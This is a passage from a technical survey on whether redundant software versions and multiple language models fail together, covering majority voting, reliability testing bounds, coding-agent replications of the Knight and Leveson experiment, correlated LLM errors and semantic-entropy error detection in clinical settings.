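This guarantee covers pairs in which one correct version is enough, such as two shutdown systems that can each stop a reactor, but it doesn't cover majority votes. Suppose that dialysis patients, premature babies and very obese patients each make up 2.5% of cases. Method A always fails on dialysis patients and premature babies, B on premature babies and obese patients, and C on obese patients and dialysis patients. Each method fails on 5% of cases, and any two fail together on only 2.5%. But two of the three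 methods fail on each group, so the vote fails on 7.5% of cases, compared with 5% for three versions built by method A.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the harm from a weak second version can outweigh the benefit of using a different method. For example, a hospital that paired a good model with a poor one for variety could have more joint failures than if it had used two versions of the good one.

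### The effective number of versions

A common way to summarise N correlated versions is by their effective number, which is the number of independent versions whose average score would have the same variance. Suppose each version scores 1 when wrong, which happens with probability p, and 0 when right. If the versions fail independently, the variance of their average score is p(1 − p)/N. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between the failures of two versions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The effective number is therefore N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

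In Nitarach's example, eight attempts with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent ones. Adding more attempts helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

This formula does not measure the benefit of voting, because it describes how much the share of wrong votes fluctuates, while the patient's dose depends on whether that share exceeds one half. In the case where 10% of patients are hard and each version fails on half of them, ρ is 0.0225/0.0475, or about 0.47. By the formula, three versions are then worth about 1.5 independent ones, yet a majority vote is wrong as often as a single version. With a positive ρ, the formula also never gives less than 1, so it cannot show when voting makes errors more likely. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation could capture how versions fail together, so they used a distribution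 of difficulty.

The formula suits averages of numerical estimates better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between the errors of 15 models on estimation questions, calculated with measures that limit the influence of extreme values. At that level of correlation, 15 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

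A majority vote can also have a minimum error rate that adding versions doesn't lower. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models whose errors depend on hidden scores, each combining a factor shared by all the models with factors of the model's own, all normally distributed. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.5 and each model fails 5% of the time, most models would still fail on about 1% of inputs, even with an unlimited number of models.

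### How much testing can establish

Since theory cannot supply the correlation, a developer might test the whole voting system and count its failures. If the system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it handles n independent, representative cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n for large n. So after 1,000 correct doses, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

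To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. For one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to establish the correct dose for each case, the larger test would take 50,000 hours, or nearly thirty working years. A single failure in n cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

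A system with a clean overall record can also have a dangerous failure rate in a small group. If 3 of 3,000 test patients are children on dialysis and the system gets all three right, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such children is 63%.

Testing can demonstrate that a system meets a modest reliability target. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. They report that the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, completed a test of this kind. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a study found that the risk would still be tolerable.

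Given Eckhardt and Lee's result, developers need evidence about the covariance before they can calculate a pair's failure rate from separate tests of each version. If they could just multiply the two rates, a few thousand tests of each version would show that two versions with failure rates of one in 1,000 make a pair that fails once in a million. Testing the pair directly would take three million tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce diversity, leaving the versions more alike in the failures that remain.

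### Why other evidence does not close the gap

Some safety requirements are far too strict to verify with any feasible test. For critical systems in civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance over 30 years of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

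Bayesian reasoning can estimate how likely a program is to keep running without failure by starting from a prior belief about its failure rate and updating that belief with evidence. If an observer starts with no information and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%. To give the program an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

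A stronger prior belief would shorten the test, but that belief needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but who will test it for only a thousand hours. The observer must already believe roughly that before the test begins, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

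A developer's past record can supply such a prior. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects and the observer started with no opinion, the probability of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next product falls short is still 1 in 12, assuming the new project resembles the old ones. Using diverse versions brings back the problem of measuring how they fail together. A mathematical proof may contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining these kinds of evidence increases confidence, but judge that the result still falls well short of the required level.

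Their argument limits what anyone can claim in advance. It does not rule out very reliable software, and they cite telephone switches that had very low downtime in use. Not every safety-critical task needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion. They observe that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk where human surgeons fail often. A dose assistant that only has to improve on a known rate of human error might therefore need thousands of test cases, which is a lot of work but possible.

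### Where language models break the assumptions

Eckhardt and Lee's model fits repeated runs of one language model well. The set of answers the language model might give replaces the population of programs, and θ(x) is the probability that it answers x wrongly. Runs with separate random draws are independent once the input is fixed, as Eckhardt and Lee's model requires. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* confirms this, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 after removing the error common to each question. The simple voting formula still fails because some questions are harder than others. For the child on dialysis in the opening example, the assistant was wrong on 60% of runs, so a majority vote of three runs would be wrong 65% of the time.

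It is easier to estimate θ for a language model than for a program written by people. Littlewood and colleagues consider θ practically impossible to estimate for a new program, because doing so would take many separately developed versions. With a language model, a developer can run the same case a hundred times and count the errors, as long as someone knows the right answer.

Different language models fit the theory less well. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the versions are a random sample of separately developed programs, but a hospital would pick from a few well-known models that may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. For two such models, p² + Var(θ) may underestimate the probability that both fail if it is based on how difficult inputs are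 for models in general. The paper also reports more correlated errors among accurate models, so the three best models may tend to fail together.

The theory also assumes a perfect voter, which is unrealistic when the voter has to compare written recommendations. If the voter independently turns a correct result into a wrong one in 0.5% of cases, the failure rate of the vote among independent versions rises from 0.7% to 1.2%, and adding more versions cannot remove the errors the voter introduces.

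The testing bound holds only if the system and the mix of cases stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. A supplier that updates its model every few months might never leave one version in place long enough to collect 300,000 cases. Doctors may also change what they ask as they come to trust the assistant. An agent's successive steps are not independent trials, because an early mistake changes the inputs to every later step.

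These departures don't determine whether voting is worthwhile for a particular set of models. In Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs written by AI agents failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by two-thirds.

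## Experiments on whether separate versions fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson directly tested the independence assumption. As Ron and colleagues describe it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. Each program decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It received a set of radar points on a plane, checked 15 conditions, such as whether three chosen points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results.

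Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from those of a reference program, and they looked for cases that two or more programs failed.

If the programs fail independently, their individual failure rates predict how many of the million test cases will make at least two of them fail. The probability that no program fails is the product of their success rates. Subtracting this and the probability that exactly one fails from 1 gives the probability that at least two fail, and multiplying that by a million gives the expected count. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because the observed count exceeded the expected count by more than their threshold of 2.576 standard deviations. Independent failures would produce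 a difference that large, in either direction, only 1% of the time. With a colleague, they later traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

One such result is enough to show that writing programs separately does not guarantee independent failures, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in other projects. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better-trained programmers, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced coincident failures.

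### The same task given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models across five agent products and asked each model to write the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. More than half of the other 21 never delivered the required program. The newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from 2026 but are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

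At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million random cases, compared with 115.36 expected if they had failed independently, a gap of 29 standard deviations. Voting still helped on average. A single program failed on an average of 387.44 cases, while a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 130.99 across all 17,296 possible sets of three. In 11,844 of those sets, the vote never failed.

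That last figure is weaker evidence about diversity than it seems, because 27 of the 48 programs had no failures when run alone. Any set with at least two of these programs always votes correctly, and there are 10,296 such sets. The other 7,000 sets contain at least two faulty programs, and differences between the faulty programs prevented any failures in only 1,548 of them (22%).

The reported totals fit exactly if 18 programs fail on the same 419 cases and two others share another 10. In that case, a three-program vote fails 419 times whenever at least two of its programs are among the 18, as they are in 31% of the sets.

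The fall in average failures also depends heavily on one program, which failed on 10,469 cases and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Voting is good at removing such an outlier. Without that program, the average for a single program would be 173 failures. If 18 programs do share the 419 cases, voting would lower that average to between 120 and 140, a cut of 20 to 30% instead of two-thirds. If failures had been independent, a vote of three programs would have failed only about 0.3 times per million cases.

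### Shared mistakes and unclear specifications

Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. This mistake appeared in programs from several agents and in all three languages.

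Two other conditions exposed an ambiguity in the specification. It requires programs to compare angles using a routine that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, but it doesn't define whether to measure an angle directly or through the angle that completes the full turn. Both methods give the same decision in exact arithmetic, but with the tolerance they can differ in borderline cases. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on these conditions because they used one method and the reference program used the other.

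Ron and colleagues attribute the shared failures largely to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for the angles, but the circle condition was clear and the programs took an invalid shortcut. A version that uses another method, or a test aimed at the geometry, can catch an invalid shortcut, but when the specification is ambiguous, a vote only shows which reading more versions chose. If a hospital protocol gave a dose per kilogram without saying whether to use actual or ideal weight, three AI assistants might all agree on the wrong one.

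Almeida and colleagues report what looks like another case of an unstated assumption. One of their tasks uses a rule that repeatedly changes a number until it reaches 1, halving it if it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Given two numbers, the program must find the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. Programs written by people failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 cases, so many programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs written by commercial AI models failed on those cases only about 2.5% of the time, but those written by smaller models that the researchers ran themselves had much the same weakness as the human-written programs.

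### Voting on 224 problems

A single task may be unusual, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* used 224 programming-contest problems. For each problem, twelve models wrote five programs in each of five languages and under each of three styles of instruction. Much as Knight and Leveson screened their programs, the researchers discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases on average, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

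The researchers calculated how much voting could improve reliability if programs failed independently. For a set of three or five programs, they used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that a majority passes one test. They raised this probability to the power of the number of tests, because a set counts as correct only if its majority passes every test. The possible gain is the result minus the average reliability of the set's members, and redundancy effectiveness is the share of that gain that voting achieved.

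Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. That was less than half of the possible gain, and the share depended on what the programs had in common:

| Programs in the set | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All sets | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All by the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
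| All from the same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Sets that mixed models, languages or instruction styles each reached 0.44. Programs by one model were still more reliable as a group (0.94 for five, compared with 0.91 for mixed models), because the screening left more programs by strong models. Because of this difference in program quality, the reliability figures alone don't show that using one model is better than mixing them.

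No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI model, had a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 in the strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five programs. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs reduced reliability. Before using several versions, a developer should therefore test whether the group is more reliable than its best member.

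Failures overlapped more on edge cases, which are often the inputs that matter most for safety. The study's overlap score, which is 0 when failures are independent, averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But the score also rises with the number of tests, because it equals the correlation multiplied by the square root of one less than that number, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Dividing by the square root gives correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a smaller difference.

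The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using only a grid's totals and ignoring where the values lay. A developer who saw only the test results could conclude that these programs were diverse, but the shared mistake might make them all fail on an untested input.

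The researchers argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are short and precisely specified. They removed 342 problems that most programs solved and 824 that most failed, so their figures apply to problems of medium difficulty. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers left out the largest ones, partly because of cost.

### Pairs that need only one correct program

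Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail, like the two reactor shutdown systems in the previous section. They took programs that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier and had 14 models write programs for the same three tasks. For each kind of pair, they calculated the improvement by dividing the average failure rate of a single program by that of the pair. They gradually removed the least reliable programs so they could compare pairs at the same average single-program failure rate. If failures are independent, the improvement is 1 divided by that single-program rate.

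| Task and average failure rate | Two programs by people | Two programs by AI | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, 1 in 10,000 | 168 times better | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 212 times better | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

A pair with one program of each kind did best on both tasks, but on the second its failures were still far from independent. On the third task, which involved the prime factors of factorials, two programs by people did better than two by AI at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 (2,093 against 1,206). Most AI programs failed nearly all the tests for that task. The researchers suspect that these programs broke output format rules, even when their method was right.

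The large ratios can mislead. Suppose 99% of the programs in a pool are perfect and the other 1% all fail on the same 1% of inputs. The average failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random pair fails only if both programs are faulty, so its average failure rate is 1 in a million. The pair is 100 times better than a single program on average, even though all the faulty programs have identical faults. Nearly all the benefit comes from the chance that at least one program is perfect, as with most of the failure-free sets in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

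Almeida and colleagues found a more extreme ratio, over 2.9 million, when they paired people's programs with those by the smaller AI models. They call the figure deceptive because almost all of the pair's reliability came from the person's program.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Voting among AI assistants can produce a wrong answer only if several of them give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on HELM, a public collection of test results, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions usually had ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

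Suppose two assistants are both wrong about the same 5% of patients and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Comparing their answers would miss the error for 3% of patients and detect a disagreement for another 2%.

A shared origin explains some of the overlap. Two of Meta's Llama models, built on the same base, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But models from Google and a company called Writer agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and the researchers know of no public link between them. On HELM, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. The newest models the study names date from 2024.

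Shared errors also affect checking by a second model. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, wrong answers that the two models shared counted as correct, which inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models.

Studies of numerical judgements also report high correlations, but these are harder to interpret. In the same study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, and the errors of models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula in the previous section, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while Spiro gives about 1.3.

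Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error includes the same outcome, and this alone produces a correlation. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters guess at random around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their guesses are independent of each other and of the outcomes, but their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. So a correlation of 0.77 does not establish that the models share blind spots. The résumé ratings have a similar problem, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's score. A better sign of shared bias in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

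Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, avoid this problem by scoring each answer as right or wrong. They compared repeated runs of one model with runs of different models, using questions that invite common misconceptions and offer one true and one false answer. The correlation between errors was 0.679 for runs of the same model and 0.396 for different models. By their calculation, ten runs of one model are equivalent to 1.42 independent forecasters, and ten different models with the lower correlation would be equivalent to 2.19. The four models in this comparison were small and released by 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GLM-4 9B. The researchers acknowledge that this type of question may have raised the correlations.

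They also traced part of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the kinds of answers that people prefer. In a model family with published versions from before and after this stage, the training raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so training can make a model more accurate while making repeated runs less useful as a check. These figures compare runs of the same model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

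### How much agreement counts as excess

Researchers need to know how often unrelated models would agree before they can call agreement excessive. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that the usual baselines leave out how hard each question is. As Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs, differences in difficulty are enough to make versions fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the data from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Garg co-wrote.

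Their alternative comes from the theory of educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each answer option two numbers, d for how easy the option is to judge correctly and a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model judges the option correctly is Φ(aθ + d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Because each wrong option has its own values, the formula can account for a wrong option that most models mistake for the right one. The researchers fitted these numbers to the results and looked for correlation in what the formula did not predict.

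On HELM, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. They also shrank on the Hugging Face data, but groups of related models remained correlated. At face value, the HELM result suggests that the models tested on it fail together only because some questions are hard.

However, a question's difficulty is estimated from the models' answers. If every model learned the same false fact, they would all get the question wrong, and the formula would treat the question as hard. The researchers demonstrated this by fitting the formula to OpenAI's models alone, which made the correlations between those models almost disappear. The correlations returned when the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so that none of it counts as excessive.

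They leave the HELM question undecided because its models may be too similar to tell the two explanations apart. On the Hugging Face data, they conclude that some excess agreement is real. The models form two clusters, which correspond more closely to developer and model family than to accuracy or skill in particular subjects.

The objection doesn't change how often models were observed to fail together. If two assistants both recommend the wrong dose for a child, she is in the same danger whether the case was hard or both had read the same mistaken source. Shared difficulty alone can cause many joint failures, as the correlation of 0.679 between repeated runs of one model shows.

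The right remedy depends on the cause. If the assistants share a mistaken source, a hospital could look for one trained on different material. If the case is hard for every language model, changing suppliers will not help, and the hospital would do better to send such cases to a pharmacist. The programming studies cannot show which cause is responsible either. *A Systematic Methodology* compares failures with a baseline in which all tests are equally hard, and the researchers acknowledge that separating edge cases from ordinary tests only partly corrects for differences in difficulty.

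### Which kinds of diversity helped

Using different models helped in most of the comparisons, but choosing a different product was not always enough to prevent shared failures. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, among pairs in which both programs failed on at least one input, 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent.

The evidence also conflicts on whether better models make more diverse errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models shared more wrong answers, while *A Systematic Methodology* found that strong models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The first study counted identical wrong choices, but the second counted failures on the same test, even if the programs' outputs differed. The second also included fewer and mostly smaller models. Neither result can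 be safely applied to the latest models.

Using different programming languages gave mixed results. It made little difference to Ron and colleagues' programs, perhaps because a mistake about circles is the same in any language, and it had a small effect on the 224 contest problems. In Almeida and colleagues' number-sequence task, when single AI programs failed at a rate of 1 in 20,000, pairing C++ with Java reduced the failure rate by a factor of 44,378, more than twice the improvement expected if failures were independent. At such low rates, few faulty programs remain in the pool, so one unusual fault can have a large effect on the ratio.

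Raising the temperature makes a model's runs less alike but can also make them worse. In Begin and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between runs from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Almeida and colleagues also found more diversity at high temperatures, but on one task the number of usable programs fell by almost half.

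Changing the style of instruction hardly affected the contest programs. Begin and colleagues had more success when they gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy.

Pairing programs written by people with programs written by AI gave the most promising result for safety-critical work, since it suggests that people and AI make different mistakes. But these were short contest programs, written before people commonly used AI help. Programmers who now rely on an AI assistant may make the same mistakes it does. None of the studies paired an AI assistant with a pharmacist or a conventional dosing program.

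### From test problems to real cases

How often versions fail together depends on how often difficult inputs occur. Ron and colleagues drew their million cases uniformly at random, so a failure on 419 of them is weak evidence of how often the same programs would fail in use. The circle mistake occurs when three points lie close to a straight line, and a real missile's track might produce such points far more often than random sampling does. Similarly, a children's intensive-care ward sees more patients on dialysis than a general set of medical questions would include.

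The experiments also count all failures equally. Two assistants that recommend slightly too little of an antibiotic count the same as two that recommend a fatal overdose, although the overdose matters far more. The versions received the correct question in every test, so the counts leave out joint failures caused by a wrong input. Ron and colleagues note that they also did not test failures such as network outages, which can stop several versions at once if the versions share a supplier.

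A hospital could estimate how often its own versions would fail together by running them on a sample of its past cases, with extra cases from rare high-risk groups. Pharmacists would establish the right dose for each case without seeing the versions' answers. The hospital could then count the patients for whom at least two versions were wrong, grouped by how much harm the error could have done.

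## Experiments on detecting errors by asking the same model repeatedly

A hospital could ask the same assistant several times, instead of adding a second one, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. The dose assistant from the opening example gives 400 mg on 60% of runs and 1,000 mg on the rest. Ten requests would all return the same dose only about 0.6% of the time, so this check would almost always produce a warning. If the assistant always gave the same answer to the same request, the check would no longer produce one.

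Disagreement is harder to measure in written answers, because "400 mg a day" and "a daily dose of 0.4 g" differ in wording but not in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that measures how much answers vary in meaning rather than wording. They designed it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

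### How semantic entropy works

The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1 and once at a temperature of 0.1. The answer at 0.1 counts as its best attempt.

A second program then groups the ten answers by meaning. It uses a language model to check whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

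The next step is to compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in the group. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that uses the model's token probabilities, and the two performed similarly. The simple version can be used with commercial assistants that do not provide those probabilities.

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the three terms in the entropy sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. The system withholds its answer if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

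The score measures how spread out the answers are, but it doesn't identify the correct one. The 7, 2 and 1 split scores 0.80 whether the seven answers are right or the two are.

Errors in grouping also affect the score. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The exact date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the program counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) add that the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the checker treats 400 mg as equivalent to both 380 mg and 420 mg, but does not treat 380 mg and 420 mg as equivalent to each other. All three doses form one group if 400 mg comes first, but 420 mg forms a second group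 if 380 mg comes first.

Li and Du let answers belong partly to several groups. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) turn each answer into a list of numbers and group answers whose numbers are close. They report that this reduces error detection only slightly.

Entropy can also overstate disagreement when a good answer contains several possibilities. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools the diagnoses from several sampled lists, computes their entropy and flags cases with high scores for extra review. But if every list named the same two diagnoses, the pooled labels would form two equal groups with entropy well above zero, even though the lists agreed completely.

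### The original experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary-school maths problems. They used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all long superseded. They withheld the reference passages that accompany some of the questions, because models that could read the passages made too few errors to study.

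"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691. P(True), which shows the model its own attempts and asks whether its best answer is true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions.

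For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again detected errors better than the alternatives, though P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected more than 20% of the claims.

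These scores count every wrong answer, including those a model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is not meant to detect consistent errors, such as common misconceptions learned from training data.

### Tests on clinical questions

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 questions about 706 medical images, 15 times each. They used base-10 logarithms, so their stricter threshold of 0.3 equals 0.69 nats. The counts in the last two columns follow from their percentages:

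| Model | Accuracy on all 706 | Questions answered after filtering | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 334 | 76.3% | 79 of 341 | 110 of 365 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 499 | 68.3% | 158 of 319 | 46 of 387 |

The paper gives GPT-4.1's filtered accuracy as 63.8%, but its results for the two sets of images add up to 68.3%, so the printed figure probably has two digits swapped.

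The same threshold stopped about three-quarters of GPT-4o's errors but only half of those made by GPT-4.1, whose answers varied less. Wienholt and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold separately for each model and use.

On the larger set of 500 images, filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59% to 79%, but much of the gain came from avoiding questions about abnormalities, which GPT-4o usually got wrong. The filter kept most questions about the type of scan but only 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. Randomly choosing the same number of questions of each type as the filter kept would have raised accuracy to about 73%. A hospital could get most of the benefit by not asking the model about abnormalities.

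On those abnormality questions, where a missed error could matter most to a patient, the filter lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 9.7%. Of the 31 answers the filter let through, 3 were right.

Time and money are smaller obstacles. Fifteen answers require 210 entailment checks, but most of the work can run in parallel, so the whole process takes about six seconds with GPT-4o. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for the checks.

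In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten openly available models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. They grouped answers by the option chosen, which avoids entailment errors. Semantic entropy was the best method overall, ahead of token probabilities and of asking the model how confident it was. But its performance varied by specialty and type of question, and it did not always detect errors better in more accurate models. Llama-3.2-3B answered only about 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, yet its entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, was the most accurate on questions about procedures, but its entropy was the worst at identifying errors.

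Agreement among repeated answers can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this agreement to measure confidence and found that even the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident on difficult clinical problems. The models in all these clinical tests date from 2025 or earlier.

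### Cheaper signals from inside the model

Researchers can avoid sampling many answers by reading the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a question. A semantic entropy probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether semantic entropy would be high. It needs only one pass through the model, but it is likely to miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses, because that is what it was trained to predict. A correctness probe is instead trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

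*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) compares semantic entropy with a correctness probe on four small models. On trivia questions, semantic entropy was better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 against 0.750). The probe was better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma 3 4B. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had almost zero entropy, so entropy could not be used to separate them, but the probe gave them different scores.

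Combining entropy with the correctness probe usually worked best. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably help the system meet a target error rate. The probe also needs labelled answers and access to the hidden state, which a hospital using a closed commercial assistant is unlikely to have.

For models that show their reasoning, Testoni and Calixto tried a signal that needs only the text of one reply. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning. A regression on these counts, trained on 40% of the questions put to the models, performed nearly as well as semantic entropy on the rest. They tested it on only two models and call it exploratory.

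### Errors that never vary

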